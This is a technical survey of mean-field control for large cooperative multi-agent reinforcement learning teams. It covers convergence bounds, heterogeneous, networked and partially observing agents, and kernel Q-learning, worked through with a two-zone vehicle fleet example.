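The example depends on states that grow forever. When the states stay inside a bounded set, two populations can drift apart only until they are as far apart as the set allows. Motte and Pham (2022), in *Quantitative propagation of chaos for mean field Markov decision process*, use this to drop the condition and accept a slower rate in exchange. Let $V_N$ be the best value the team can reach and $V$ the best value in the limit. Then

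$$|V_N - V| \le C\,M_N^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \min\Big(1, \frac{|\ln\gamma|}{\ln(2K_f)}\Big)$$

where $M_N$ is the expected distance, in the worst case, between a distribution of states and actions and a random sample of $N$ agents from it. For finitely many states and actions, $M_N$ is of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. If $2K_f \le 1$, $\alpha$ is 1.

The exponent $\alpha$ depends on how quickly differences grow relative to how quickly rewards are discounted. A small difference $\varepsilon$ between two starting distributions can grow by a factor of $2K_f$ per step, so it takes about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\ln(2K_f)$ steps to reach order 1. By then, discounting has reduced the weight of future rewards to $\varepsilon^{|\ln\gamma|/\ln(2K_f)}$, so the value can change by an amount of order $\varepsilon^\alpha$, which is much more than $\varepsilon$ when $\alpha$ is small.

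Motte and Pham also avoid following the two distributions through time. Let $T_N$ and $T$ stand for the right-hand sides of the Bellman equations of the team and of the limit. Then $V_N = T_N V_N$ and $V = TV$, and applying $T_N$ to two functions shrinks the difference between them by the factor $\gamma$. Writing $\|\cdot\|$ for the largest absolute difference,

$$\|V_N - V\| \le \|T_N V_N - T_N V\| + \|T_N V - T V\| \le \gamma\|V_N - V\| + \|T_N V - T V\|$$

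so $\|V_N - V\|$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the error of a single step. The team's optimum here ranges over all policies, including those that give every agent a different role and let it react to everyone else's random shocks.

The bound shrinks slowly with population size when planners give future rewards a lot of weight. The fleet has $K_f = 1$, because a vehicle's next zone depends fully on its current zone and action. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the exponent $\alpha$ is 0.15, and the bound shrinks like $N^{-0.076}$, so halving it takes about 9,000 times as many vehicles. At $\gamma = 0.99$, ten times as many vehicles lower the bound by less than 2 per cent. The fleet's actual error falls much faster than the bound.

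Two of their theorems cover ways for a finite team to use the limit's policy. In the first, a coordinator assigns actions so that the team's state-action shares come as close as possible to those the policy prescribes, which in the fleet means picking ten specific vehicles. This assignment can be hard to compute. In the second, each agent samples its own action from the policy, using the team's current distribution as input. For finite state spaces, both methods have the same guaranteed convergence rate. *Non-Exchangeable Mean Field Markov Decision Processes with common noise* (2026) proves a bound with the same kind of exponent for agents that are not interchangeable.

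Other proofs assume that the effects of disturbances fade over time. If an old error shrank by a factor $\rho < 1$ at each step, the recursion above would keep $e_t$ below $b/((1-\rho)\sqrt{N})$ at all times, whatever the discount factor. *Uniform-in-Time Convergence Rates to a Nonlinear Markov Chain* (Cohen and Huffman, 2025) proves a result of this kind for agents that jump between finitely many states at rates that depend on the distribution. If the limit converges exponentially fast to a unique stationary distribution and depends smoothly enough on the starting distribution, the error in the expected value of any sufficiently smooth function of the distribution is at most $C/N$ at all times. The rule that sets the jump rates is fixed, so the theorem applies to evaluating a given policy, not to finding the best one. Cohen and Huffman also cite an example by Malrieu, for continuous states,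 in which the limit converges to the same distribution from every start, but the finite system's error does not stay uniformly small.

Stability also helps when there is no discounting, which is when the condition $\gamma K < 1$ is hardest to satisfy. In a restless bandit problem, $N$ machines change state independently, and the operator may activate only a fixed number of them at each step. *Unichain and Aperiodicity are Sufficient for Asymptotic Optimality of Average-Reward Restless Bandits* (2024) gives policies whose long-run average reward per machine is within order $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the optimum. It assumes only that a single machine has one recurrent set of states and does not cycle with a fixed period. For linear dynamics and quadratic costs, *Uniform-in-time convergence and turnpike properties of linear-quadratic mean field control problems* (2026) obtains convergence bounds that do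 not worsen as the time horizon grows.

Bayraktar and Kara (2023), in *Infinite Horizon Average Cost Optimality Criteria for Mean-Field Control*, treat more general dynamics under a long-run average cost. They prove that the team's optimal cost converges to that of the mean-field limit as the number of agents grows, provided that costs and transitions are continuous enough. They also show that if all agents use the optimal policy from the limit, the result is nearly optimal for a large enough team, even when the exact optimum requires identical agents to act differently.

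### Propagation of chaos

The agents' draws within one step are independent, but their paths over several steps are not, because they all react to the same empirical distribution. This dependence disappears as $N$ grows, which is called propagation of chaos. The term comes from the kinetic theory of gases, where "chaos" means statistical independence. If the agents start independent, the joint behaviour of any fixed number $k$ of them approaches that of $k$ independent copies of one typical agent, each responding to the mean field.

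The reason is that one agent makes up only $1/N$ of the distribution. In the fleet, a vehicle's coin toss changes the share in A by $1/N$, and so changes every other vehicle's later probability of moving by an amount of order $1/N$. Cohen and Huffman cite a theorem of Lacker and Le Flem that, for a class of continuous systems, the distance between the joint law of $k$ agents and that of $k$ independent copies is of order $k/N$ at all times. Two vehicles out of 5,000 are thus almost independent. The bound is weak for all 5,000 together, but the bound for pairs is enough to control the variance of a share, which depends only on how each agent varies and how pairs of agents vary together.

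Common noise does not average out, so with it the agents become independent only for a given sequence of shared shocks.

Cooperation adds a difficulty, because a planner may correlate the agents on purpose, as the dispatcher does, and then no law of large numbers applies to them. Proofs therefore establish two inequalities. The first, that the finite team does nearly as well as the limit, can be shown by letting every agent follow the limit's policy independently. The second, that the team cannot do much better than the limit, must hold for every coordinated scheme the team might use. Finite teams can do somewhat better. For example, if vehicles changed zones at random with probability 0.5 whatever the planner did, and the reward were the squared distance of the share in A from 0.5, a finite fleet would earn $1/(4N)$ per step on average and an infinite fleet would earn zero.

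In *The optimal rate of convergence in mean field control*, Munoz (2026) proves the harder inequality at the best possible rate for agents that move in continuous space and time. Each agent steers its velocity while independent random noise disturbs it. Over a finite horizon, the planner minimises steering effort plus a cost that depends on the distribution of agents. For any coordinated scheme and any outcome of the noise, Munoz constructs a smooth flow of mass that an infinite population could follow. Each agent contributes a piece of mass $1/N$, which moves with the agent's steering but spreads out evenly instead of being moved randomly by the noise. At short intervals, the construction reassigns the pieces to the nearest agents. This adds nothing to the cost, because only the labels change. The flow stays close to the team, so the infinite population can achieve nearly the same cost.

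### Why the rate depends on dimension

The results for continuous states measure distance differently. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that mass must travel to turn one into the other. In this measure, $N$ independent samples from a distribution on a $d$-dimensional space approximate it, in the worst case, with an error of order

$$N^{-1/2} \;\text{for } d=1, \qquad N^{-1/2}\sqrt{\log N} \;\text{for } d=2, \qquad N^{-1/d} \;\text{for } d\ge 3$$

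If $N$ agents have to represent an even spread over a $d$-dimensional cube of side 1, each of them represents a volume of $1/N$, and a small cube of that volume has side $N^{-1/d}$. Wherever the planner puts the agents, most points of the cube are about that far from the nearest one, so the error scales as $N^{-1/d}$. A drone with three position and three velocity coordinates has $d = 6$, so halving the error takes 64 times as many drones.

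When the state space is finite, the error bound still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, but its constant grows with the number of states, through a factor of $\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|}$. Cutting each of the drone's coordinates into ten intervals gives a million states, so this factor is 1,000.

Munoz proves that the value error matches these sampling rates in every dimension $d \ge 2$ when the cost is only Lipschitz in the distribution, and a known counterexample rules out a faster rate for that class of costs. In one dimension, the team does better than random sampling. Agents spaced regularly along a line represent a distribution with error $1/N$, compared with $1/\sqrt{N}$ for independent samples, but noise keeps pushing them out of position and it takes effort to hold them there.

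Munoz finds the best trade-off between error and effort. If $\lambda$ is the strength with which the planner holds the agents in an even arrangement, the error is about $(N\lambda)^{-1/3}$ and the penalty for the effort is about $(\lambda/N)^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. The two are equal, at order $N^{-4/7}$, when $\lambda$ is about $N^{5/7}$. No scheme achieves a better power of $N$. For 5,000 agents, $N^{-1/2}$ is 0.014, $N^{-4/7}$ is 0.008 and $1/N$ is 0.0002, so in this setting coordination gets only part of the way from $N^{-1/2}$ to $1/N$.

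### When the gap shrinks like 1/N

The error in value can be smaller than the sampling error in the distribution. Suppose the fleet's reward fell with the square of the distance from 0.7 instead of the distance itself. The expected loss in the second step would then be the variance of the share in A, which falls a hundredfold, from 0.0024 to 0.000024, when the fleet grows from 50 vehicles to 5,000.

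The same happens whenever the limit's value function is smooth. In its expansion around the mean field, the first-order term is proportional to the random deviation, which averages to zero, and the second-order term is proportional to the deviation's variance, which is of order $1/N$. *Stochastic Control Methods for Optimization* (2026) proves a value error of order $1/N$ per agent when the limit's value function has the derivatives this argument needs. Convex and sufficiently smooth costs also give $1/N$, according to the survey of earlier results in *Approximately optimal distributed controls for high-dimensional stochastic systems with pairwise interaction* (2025).

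The fleet's original value function, $10 - 1.1|m-0.7|$, has a corner at 0.7, and the planner steers the fleet exactly there. Deviations in either direction lower the reward, so they do not cancel. Optimal policies often steer a population to a corner, since the best distribution is often one where two different kinds of loss balance.

If the value function is linear near the point where the population operates, it has no second-order term there either, so random errors cancel unless they are large enough to leave the linear region. The probability of that falls exponentially with $N$, which is how some restless bandit policies come within order $e^{-cN}$ of the optimum, for some constant $c$. Earlier proofs of this rate assumed, among other things, that the population converges to the optimal distribution from every starting point. *Achieving Exponential Asymptotic Optimality in Average-Reward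 Restless Bandits without Global Attractor Assumption* (2024) removes that assumption.

### Constants and small teams

A rate describes how the error changes with $N$, but not how large the error is for a given team. Some theorems give no rate. *Near Optimality of Discrete-Time Approximations* (2025) drops a convexity condition that earlier work on continuous-time problems needed for near-optimal policies, but its basic guarantee is only that the error falls below any chosen margin once $N$ is large enough.

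The constant in the proof by Gu and colleagues can be calculated. For the fleet under timetables, $K = 1$, $L_P = 0$, $L_r = 1/2$, rewards are at most 1, and there are two states and two actions. The recursion gives $e_t \le 6.7\,t/\sqrt{N}$. Weighting this by the discount factor and the sensitivity of rewards gives $C \approx 1{,}216$ at $\gamma = 0.9$. For 50 vehicles, the theorem guarantees that the team's value is within 172 of the limit's. But rewards in this problem lie between 0.2 and 1, so no two totals can differ by more than 8. The bound falls below 8 at about 23,000 vehicles and below 0.1 at about 148 million. The actual gap for the coin-toss timetable is 0.35 at 50 vehicles and 0.035 at 5,000.

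Much of this slack arises because the same constants must cover every timetable and every problem. A proof for one particular system could give a tighter bound, but for a team of 20 or 50 agents it is usually easier to simulate the mean-field limit's policy with the real number of agents and measure the loss.

Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep the finite team's randomness in the model. Their agents do not affect each other's movements, and the team's cost depends on travel and on how far its final arrangement is from a set of targets. A single-agent policy learns the expected cost of reaching each target from each state, and a matching algorithm then assigns agents to targets at the lowest total cost. They prove that, for any $N$, the team's optimal cost is at most the cost of this assignment. The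 two are equal when movements are deterministic. When movements are random, the optimal planner can do better because it can swap targets between agents after seeing which ones were delayed. They trained the policy with 20 vehicles in a simulation of deliveries in southern Manhattan. Without retraining, it cut travel times by 15 to 21 per cent compared with shortest-path routing on fleets of 1 to 100 vehicles.

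## Agents that differ, form a network or see only part of the population

The $1/\sqrt{N}$ proof assumes that all agents have the same dynamics and rewards, respond equally to all the others, know the current distribution and act at every step. Few real fleets satisfy all of these assumptions. For each assumption, researchers have proved results that do without it, but every such result has a drawback, usually a larger planning problem, a stricter smoothness condition or a narrower set of policies.

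### Several kinds of agent

A company that runs cars and trucks can treat them as two populations that affect each other. *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) bounds the error of the mean-field approximation for $K$ such classes, where class $k$ has $N_k$ agents with the same dynamics and rewards. The planner tracks how the members of each class are distributed over states and gives each class its own rule.

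The error depends on which distributions the agents respond to. The last column of this table gives the size of the error for a fleet of 4,900 cars and 100 trucks. Every entry omits a factor of order $\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|}+\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|}$, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants.

| Rewards and transitions depend on | Order of the error | Cars and trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Each class's numbers as shares of the whole fleet, such as trucks in A among all vehicles | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \sqrt{N_k}$ | 0.016 |
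| Shares within each class, such as trucks in A among all trucks | $\sum_k 1/\sqrt{N_k}$ | 0.114 |
| Totals only, such as all vehicles in A among all vehicles | $\frac{c_1}{N}\sum_k \sqrt{N_k} + \frac{c_2}{\sqrt{N}}$ | $0.016\,c_1 + 0.014\,c_2$ |

For 5,000 identical vehicles the figure would be 0.014. The trucks barely change it if only their share of the whole fleet matters, because 100 trucks are 2 per cent of the vehicles. But if the company wants half of its trucks in each zone, the random moves of 100 trucks produce an error seven times larger, and adding more cars does not reduce it. Even when only totals matter, the classes add a separate term, because cars and trucks may respond differently to the same totals.

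With $K$ classes of equal size, the error in the table's first row is $\sqrt{K/N}$. If every agent is its own class, this equals 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee. The planner's problem also grows with the number of classes. A rule and a distribution take three numbers for one class of vehicles and six for cars and trucks together, so a grid with steps of 0.1 grows from 1,331 points to about 1.8 million.

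The proofs also require the discount factor times a sensitivity constant to be below 1, much like the condition in Gu and colleagues' theorem. When shares within classes matter, the number of classes multiplies the Lipschitz constants in this condition. At $\gamma = 0.99$, with five classes and policies that ignore the distribution, $L_P$ must be below about 0.001, a fifth of the limit for a single class.

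### One agent that counts by itself

A class with one member gets no useful bound, because one agent's randomness never averages out. Yet many systems have such an agent. Cui, Fabian and colleagues (2023), in *Major-Minor Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of traffic lights among cars and of a truck that carries many delivery drones. They leave this "major" agent out of the distribution and give it its own state $x^0$ and action $u^0$. The planner's state is then the pair $(x^0,\mu)$, and at each step it chooses both $u^0$ and a rule $h$ for the many "minor" agents:

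$$V(x^0,\mu) = \max_{h,\,u^0}\Big\{ r(x^0,u^0,\mu) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(x^{0\prime},\mu')\big]\Big\}$$

Here $\mu'$ is a deterministic function of $\mu$, $h$, $x^0$ and $u^0$, as in the basic model, while the major agent's next state $x^{0\prime}$ is random and depends on $\mu$. In the two-zone fleet, the bridge could be the major agent, with the number of waiting ships as its state and raising or lowering as its action. A bridge that closes at random, without an operator, is a major agent with no actions, so this model includes common noise as a special case.

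For finitely many minor states, Cui and colleagues prove that the finite system approaches the limit at rate $1/\sqrt{N}$ at every fixed time. The result assumes that the dynamics, rewards and both kinds of policy are Lipschitz in the distribution. A traffic light that turns green as soon as half the cars are waiting on one road violates this assumption, because a tiny change in the share of cars waiting there can flip the light.

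The method suits only a few major agents because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of major agents. Ten major agents with ten states each have $10^{10}$ joint states. The guarantee also shows only that the limit's solution is near-optimal among policies that all minor agents share. Cui and colleagues think the solution is plausibly also near-optimal among policies that give agents different roles, but they note that general results are scarce.

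### Dense networks

As Carmona and Laurière point out, symmetry is what guarantees that every agent faces the same distribution. In a network, an agent responds to its neighbours, and each agent's neighbours are different. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Graphon Mean-Field Control for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, handle this by giving each agent a label $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A function $W(\alpha,\beta)$, called a graphon, gives the strength of the link between the agents labelled $\alpha$ and $\beta$, or the probability that a link exists. Agent $\alpha$ then responds to a weighted distribution:

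$$\mu^{\alpha,W} = \int_0^1 W(\alpha,\beta)\,\mu^{\beta}\,d\beta$$

Suppose the population consists of two towns of equal size, with link strength 0.8 within a town and 0.2 between them. If $\mu^1$ and $\mu^2$ are the two towns' distributions, an agent in the first town responds to $0.4\mu^1 + 0.1\mu^2$, and an agent in the second responds to $0.1\mu^1 + 0.4\mu^2$.

The planner now needs a distribution and a rule for each of infinitely many labels. In principle this is still ordinary mean-field control, because the label can be a fixed part of an agent's state. To make the problem finite, Hu and colleagues divide the labels into $M$ blocks and treat the agents in each block as identical, which leads back to a problem with $M$ classes. Two blocks represent the two towns exactly.

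The team's best value converges to the limit's value as $N$ grows, but at rate $1/\sqrt{N}$ only if the networks approach the graphon that fast. The graphon must be at least piecewise Lipschitz, and agents with similar labels must follow similar policies, which depend only on the agent's own state. For the block version, Hu and colleagues prove near-optimality when $\gamma(L_P+1)<1$ and both $N$ and the number of blocks $M$ are large enough. They give no rate in $M$, so the theorem does not show how many blocks are enough.

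The networks must also be dense, with each agent linked to a fixed fraction of the population. A road junction has about four neighbours, however large the city is. The formula for a finite team divides each neighbour's contribution by the number of junctions, $N$, so the neighbours' total effect goes to zero as the city grows. The graphon limit therefore describes a city whose junctions do not interact.

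### Sparse networks

Dividing by four instead of $N$ would keep the interaction, but four neighbours are too few for their randomness to average out. The population distribution then no longer determines what happens next. *Mean-Field Control on Sparse Graphs* (Schmidt and Cui, 2026) illustrates this with an infection among 60 people in 20 separate triangles, with five people initially infected. If the five fill one triangle and two places in another, they expose one healthy person. If they are in five different triangles, they expose ten. The infected share is 5/60 in both cases, so a planner who knows only that share cannot tell them apart.

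Schmidt and Cui therefore define the planner's state as the distribution of local neighborhoods over all agents. An agent's neighborhood includes everything within $k$ links of it, meaning who is connected to whom and what state each agent is in. The frequency of each neighborhood pattern must converge as the network grows, which happens, for example, in random networks where the average number of links per agent stays fixed.

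This state can be very large. If agents have two possible states and four neighbours each, and the network has no loops, there are 10 patterns of states within one link of an agent, 660 within two links and about 283 million within three.

The paper's main theorem shows that the planner's value at time $t$ depends only on patterns of radius $T-t$, so the problem gets smaller as the end approaches. An agent's next state depends only on its own state, its action and its neighbours' states, so influence travels one link per step. With $T-t$ steps remaining, nothing further than $T-t$ links away can affect an agent's rewards before the end. This argument works when each agent's rule depends only on its immediate neighbours, as in the paper's basic set-up.

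Schmidt and Cui also conclude that the optimal policy never needs information from more than $T-t$ links away. This does not follow for a team, because an agent's action affects other agents' rewards too. For example, suppose four agents, W, X, Y and Z, are in a row with two steps left. W chooses its next state, 0 or 1. Y's next state will be a copy of Z's current state. At the last step, X earns 1 if W and Y differ. To secure that reward, W has to know Z's state, and Z is three links away.

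Another theorem bounds the loss from looking only $k$ links away, and the bound falls exponentially with $k$. It requires $\alpha\Delta^2 < 1$, where $\Delta$ is the largest number of neighbours and $\alpha$ is the maximum effect that changing one nearby agent's state can have on an agent's transition probabilities. On a square grid, $\alpha$ must be below 1/16. The condition also applies to the agent's own state, so the theorem does not cover an illness that usually lasts from one step to the next. The proof is based on one agent's own rewards, so the example with W and Z is a problem for it too.

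The best value for a finite network converges to the limit's value, but the theorem gives no rate and covers only finite horizons.

### Agents that cannot see the distribution

The policies in the basic theorem depend on the team's current distribution. Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022), in *On the Near-Optimality of Local Policies in Large Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that in a fast-changing network, such as vehicles that communicate with one another, this distribution may be out of date by the time anyone has collected it. Their agents instead act as if the team's distribution followed the infinite population's path, which an agent can compute in advance if it knows the dynamics and the starting distribution and there is no common noise.

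In a large team of $N$ agents, policies that do not use the population distribution provably lose little value. Their value can be within order $(\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|}+\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|})/\sqrt{N}$ of that of the best policy that uses the distribution, under the usual kind of condition on $\gamma$ and the Lipschitz constants. The term $\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|}$ disappears if rewards and transitions do not depend on the other agents' actions. An attempt to remove the dependence on the number of states in a similar way failed.

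The coin-toss timetable in the two-zone example is a policy of this kind. With 50 vehicles it loses 0.35, while a dispatcher who counts the vehicles and corrects the surplus or shortfall loses about 0.04.

The vehicles cannot make that correction themselves without seeing the share in A. Suppose 10 vehicles should leave B, but 13 leave in one run and 7 in another. Three vehicles should then return to B in the first run, and three more should leave it in the second. A vehicle in A knows only its own zone and the time, which are the same in both runs, so it must behave the same way in both.

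No rule based only on a vehicle's own zone and the time can reduce the standard deviation of the share in A below 0.049. Vehicles that cannot observe each other move independently, so the variance of the number in A is the sum of $p(1-p)$ over all vehicles, where $p$ is a vehicle's probability of being in A. To keep the average share at 0.7, the probability for a vehicle that started in A and the probability for one that started in B must add up to 1.4. The variance is then smallest when one of them is 1 and the other is 0.4, as under the timetable.

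Vehicles that see the share can do much better, even without a dispatcher. If A has 38 vehicles, three too many, each of them leaves with probability 3/38. This removes the surplus on average, leaving an error with a standard deviation of about 1.7 vehicles. One such correction turns an error of $e$ vehicles into one of about $\sqrt{e}$. In a fleet of 5,000, a typical error of 24 vehicles shrinks to about 5 in one step.

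The advantage of seeing the distribution shrinks as the team grows only if there is no common noise. When the bridge closes at random, a fixed timetable does worse than the best policy even in an infinitely large fleet, so someone has to observe the bridge or the share of the fleet in A.

### Agents that see only part of their own situation

Some agents do not even know their own state exactly. *Learning Decentralized Partially Observable Mean Field Control for Artificial Collective Behavior* (Cui, Hauck and colleagues, 2023) gives each agent an observation that depends on its state and on the distribution, such as the headings of nearby agents. All agents share one memoryless rule that maps the current observation and the time to action probabilities.

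They solve the problem by giving the planner more information during training than the agents will have later. Since the infinite population's path is known in advance, a policy that depends on the distribution has no advantage over one that depends on the time step. The planner can treat the distribution as its state, find the best rule for each distribution, and then substitute the computed path into the policy. This gives one rule for each time step, which an agent can follow using only its observation and the current time step.

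Cui and colleagues avoid the NEXP-completeness of the general problem by solving a narrower one, in which agents are interchangeable in the limit, share the same rules and have no memory. A designer can give an agent memory by including past observations in its state, but this makes the state larger. The guarantee requires a known starting distribution, and the theory leaves out common noise. The error is of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ for finitely many states and actions, while for continuous ones the theorem proves convergence without a rate.

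The planner must not randomise over rules here. Suppose there are two zones and the reward is highest when all vehicles gather in one of them, no matter which. A planner could toss one coin for the whole fleet, but if the vehicles later run the policy separately, each tosses its own coin and about half go to each zone. Cui and colleagues prove that, for finitely many actions, a planner that does not randomise can be optimal, so this restriction does not lower the best achievable reward.

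Smooth dynamics matter in this setting too. Suppose each vehicle starts in zone A independently with probability 0.5, and the dynamics change abruptly when the share in A crosses 0.5. An infinite fleet starts with a share of exactly 0.5. A fleet of 50 starts above or below 0.5 in 89 per cent of runs, so the limit describes a case that is rare in the real fleet.

### Idle agents

In some learning methods, each agent responds to the average action of the others. A vehicle on a long trip makes no decision until it arrives, so it has no action to include in that average. Yang (2026), in *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony*, argues that using the vehicle's last action instead introduces a bias that does not vanish as the team grows. The distribution of agents' states is still defined, because a vehicle on the road is always in some state, such as "in transit".

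If $B$ of the $N$ agents act at a given step, chosen without regard to their states, the distribution changes according to

$$\mu'(s') = \sum_s \mu(s)\Big[\tfrac{B}{N}\sum_a \pi(a|s,\mu)\,p(s'|s,a,\mu) + \big(1-\tfrac{B}{N}\big)\,p_0(s'|s,\mu)\Big]$$

where $p_0$ gives the transition probabilities of idle agents. With $B=N$ this is the ordinary update.

Yang's $1/\sqrt{N}$ bound limits how much one agent in a finite population could gain by deviating from an equilibrium policy, so it applies to games and does not cover a planner's policy. It also requires $\frac{B}{N}(\rho+L_P) + (1-\frac{B}{N})(\rho_0+L_{p_0}) < 1$. Here $\rho$ measures how strongly an acting agent's next state depends on its current one, in the worst case over all policies, and $\rho_0$ is the same measure for idle agents. A value of 1 means that two agents in different states may have no possible next state in common.

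Under some policies for the two-zone fleet, vehicles almost never move, so $\rho = 1$ and the condition fails. The same happens whenever agents can choose to stay where they are. The constant in the bound depends on the number of steps but not on $B$. If one agent acts at a time, it takes $N$ steps for every agent to act once.

When an agent's state determines whether it is idle, a planner has the simpler option of adding idle states in which the only action is to wait. The basic theorem then applies to the larger set of states.

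### Budgets and capacity limits

A planner may also face a constraint, such as a fuel budget. The basic theorem extends to such costs because its proof works for any average quantity that is bounded and smooth. If every policy's expected cost in a team of $N$ is within $C/\sqrt{N}$ of its cost in the mean-field limit, the planner can solve the mean-field problem with the budget reduced by $C/\sqrt{N}$, and the real team will stay within the true budget on average. The smaller budget lowers the reward by an amount of the same order, provided that some policy stays below the budget by a fixed margin.

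This controls the average over many runs, so a single run can still exceed the limit. Suppose a fleet of 50 vehicles starts evenly split between zones A and B, and A has 35 parking places. If each vehicle in B moves to A with probability 0.4, the expected number in A is 35, and the fleet exceeds the limit in 41 per cent of runs. Lowering the probability to 0.25 reduces this to 3 per cent, but the average share of the fleet in A is then only 0.625.

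| Assumption in the basic proof | What replaces it | Price |
|---|---|---|
| All agents are alike | $K$ classes with a rule for each | The error grows with $K$ and can depend on the smallest class; the planner's grid grows exponentially in $K$ |
| No single agent has much influence | Major agents with their own states and actions | The major agents' states multiply; the mean field becomes random |
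| Each agent responds equally to all others | A graphon, or blocks of similar agents | Each agent must have links to a fixed fraction of the population; the rate depends on the networks |
| Each agent has many neighbours | A distribution over local patterns | No rate in $N$; finite horizon; the number of patterns explodes with the radius |
| Agents see the distribution | A path computed in advance | Known starting distribution and dynamics; no common noise; a loss of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ |
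| Agents see their own states | Shared rules that read observations | No memory unless it is part of the state; no common noise |
| Every agent acts at every step | An update with idle agents | The bound is for games and fails if agents can stay put |
| Only reward matters | A slightly reduced budget | The limit holds on average, not in every run |

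## Algorithms that learn the planner's policy

So far the planner has known the update $\Phi$ and the average reward $r(\mu,h)$. A company that cannot predict how traffic responds to its own vehicles must learn by trial and error which rule works best at each distribution. Some methods estimate the distribution-level Q-function on a grid, and others adjust a policy's parameters directly.

### Kernel Q-learning

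Gu and colleagues lay a grid over all pairs of a distribution and a rule, fine enough that every pair lies within $\varepsilon$ of some grid point. For the two-zone fleet, steps of 0.1 give 1,331 points. In the first stage of their algorithm, MFC-K-Q, the planner tries rules from the grid and records the average reward and the next distribution each time. Each grid point $c^i$ stores $\hat r(c^i)$ and $\hat\Phi(c^i)$, the averages of the rewards and next distributions recorded for pairs within $\varepsilon$ of it. Collection stops once every grid point has data.

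The rest is computation on the stored data. Starting from a table of zeros, the algorithm repeats

$$q(c^i) \leftarrow \hat r(c^i) + \gamma \max_{h} \sum_j K\big(c^j,(\hat\Phi(c^i),h)\big)\,q(c^j)$$

where $h$ ranges over the rules in the grid. The next distribution usually falls between grid points, so the sum estimates its value from the stored values nearby. The weights $K$ are non-negative, add up to 1 and vanish for grid points more than $\varepsilon$ away. Suppose the fleet's next share in A is 0.68. With weights of 0.8 on the row for 0.7 and 0.2 on the row for 0.6, the estimate is 9.960, and the true value is 9.978.

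One visit per grid point is enough because $\Phi$ is deterministic, so the same rule at the same distribution always gives the same result. Ordinary Q-learning has to average over random outcomes, so it moves each entry only part of the way towards each new observation, while MFC-K-Q replaces the entry outright. A weighted average cannot enlarge the difference between two tables, so each round multiplies the distance to the final table by at most $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, with rewards of at most 1, 66 rounds bring the table within 0.01 of the final one.

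That limit differs from the true Q-function for three reasons: the planner uses only grid rules, the kernel blurs values between grid points, and the stored data come from nearby pairs. Let $\bar L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the average reward, $L_\Phi = 2L_P+1$ that of $\Phi$, $L_K$ that of the weights, $N_K$ the largest number of grid points that have positive weight at once, and $V_{\max}$ the largest possible total reward. If $\gamma L_\Phi < 1$, Gu and colleagues bound the error by

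$$\left(\frac{\bar L + 2\gamma N_K L_K V_{\max} L_\Phi}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\bar L}{(1-\gamma L_\Phi)(1-\gamma)}\right)\varepsilon$$

This bound does not go to zero with $\varepsilon$, despite its factor of $\varepsilon$, because $L_K$ grows as the grid gets finer. At any point, some grid point has a weight of at least $1/N_K$, and that weight must fall to zero within a distance of about $2\varepsilon$, so $L_K$ is at least $1/(2N_K\varepsilon)$. The term with $L_K$ therefore never drops below $\gamma L_\Phi V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma \ge 2/3$ this is at least $2V_{\max}$, which no error can exceed, so the bound gives no information.

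The result still holds if the last step instead compares the table with the true Q-function for grid rules, whose Lipschitz constant is $L_Q = \bar L/(1-\gamma L_\Phi)$. Each round multiplies the old error by $\gamma$ and adds at most $\bar L\varepsilon$ for the reward, $\gamma L_Q L_\Phi\varepsilon$ for the next distribution and $\gamma L_Q\varepsilon$ for the kernel average. The error at the grid points is then at most $\varepsilon\,(\bar L + \gamma L_Q(1+L_\Phi))/(1-\gamma)$, which shrinks with $\varepsilon$.

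Collecting the data can take a long time, because the planner has to steer the population to each grid point. Gu and colleagues assume that grid rules can bring the population from any distribution to within $\varepsilon$ of any other in at most $M$ steps. Suppose the planner picks a rule at random with probability at least $p$ in each step, from $H$ rules in the grid. The chance of drawing the right $M+1$ rules in a row is then at least $(p/H)^{M+1}$. Adding up the waiting times for all $G$ grid points gives an expected collection time of at most

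$$(M+1)\left(\frac{H}{p}\right)^{M+1}\ln G$$

The number of agents does not appear in the bound. For the fleet, $H = 121$ and one step is enough to reach any share, so with $p = 1$ the bound is about 211,000 steps. But $H$ grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^{|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{A}|-1)}$. With ten states and five actions, a grid with a spacing of 0.1 has about $10^{30}$ rules, and the bound exceeds $10^{60}$ steps.

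The bound on collection time also depends on the number of agents if the grid has to match the accuracy of the mean-field limit. Under further smoothness conditions, the learned Q-function differs from that of a team of $N$ agents by a term of order $\varepsilon$ plus a term of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. Making the first term as small as the second requires $\varepsilon$ of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, and the bound for the fleet then grows like $N^2$, up to a logarithmic factor.

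### Q-learning on a discretised simplex

Under common noise, one visit is not enough, because the same rule can lead to different distributions. Carmona and Laurière analyse ordinary Q-learning for this case. They use a finite set of distributions and a finite set of rules, and after each step they round the next distribution $\mu'$ to the nearest one in the set. The update is

$$Q(\mu,h) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(\mu,h) + \eta\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{h'} Q(\mu',h')\big)$$

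where the learning rate $\eta$ is $1/(1+n)^{\kappa}$ after $n$ visits to the entry, for some $\kappa$ between 1/2 and 1.

Rounding changes the problem. If the fleet's share in A is 0.6 and 10 per cent of the vehicles in B move to A, the true share becomes 0.64, but on a grid with steps of 0.1 the algorithm rounds it back to 0.6. The fleet pays for the move, but its share in the algorithm's model doesn't change. If 20 per cent move, the true share becomes 0.68 and the algorithm rounds it up to 0.7. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the kernel average did better than rounding.

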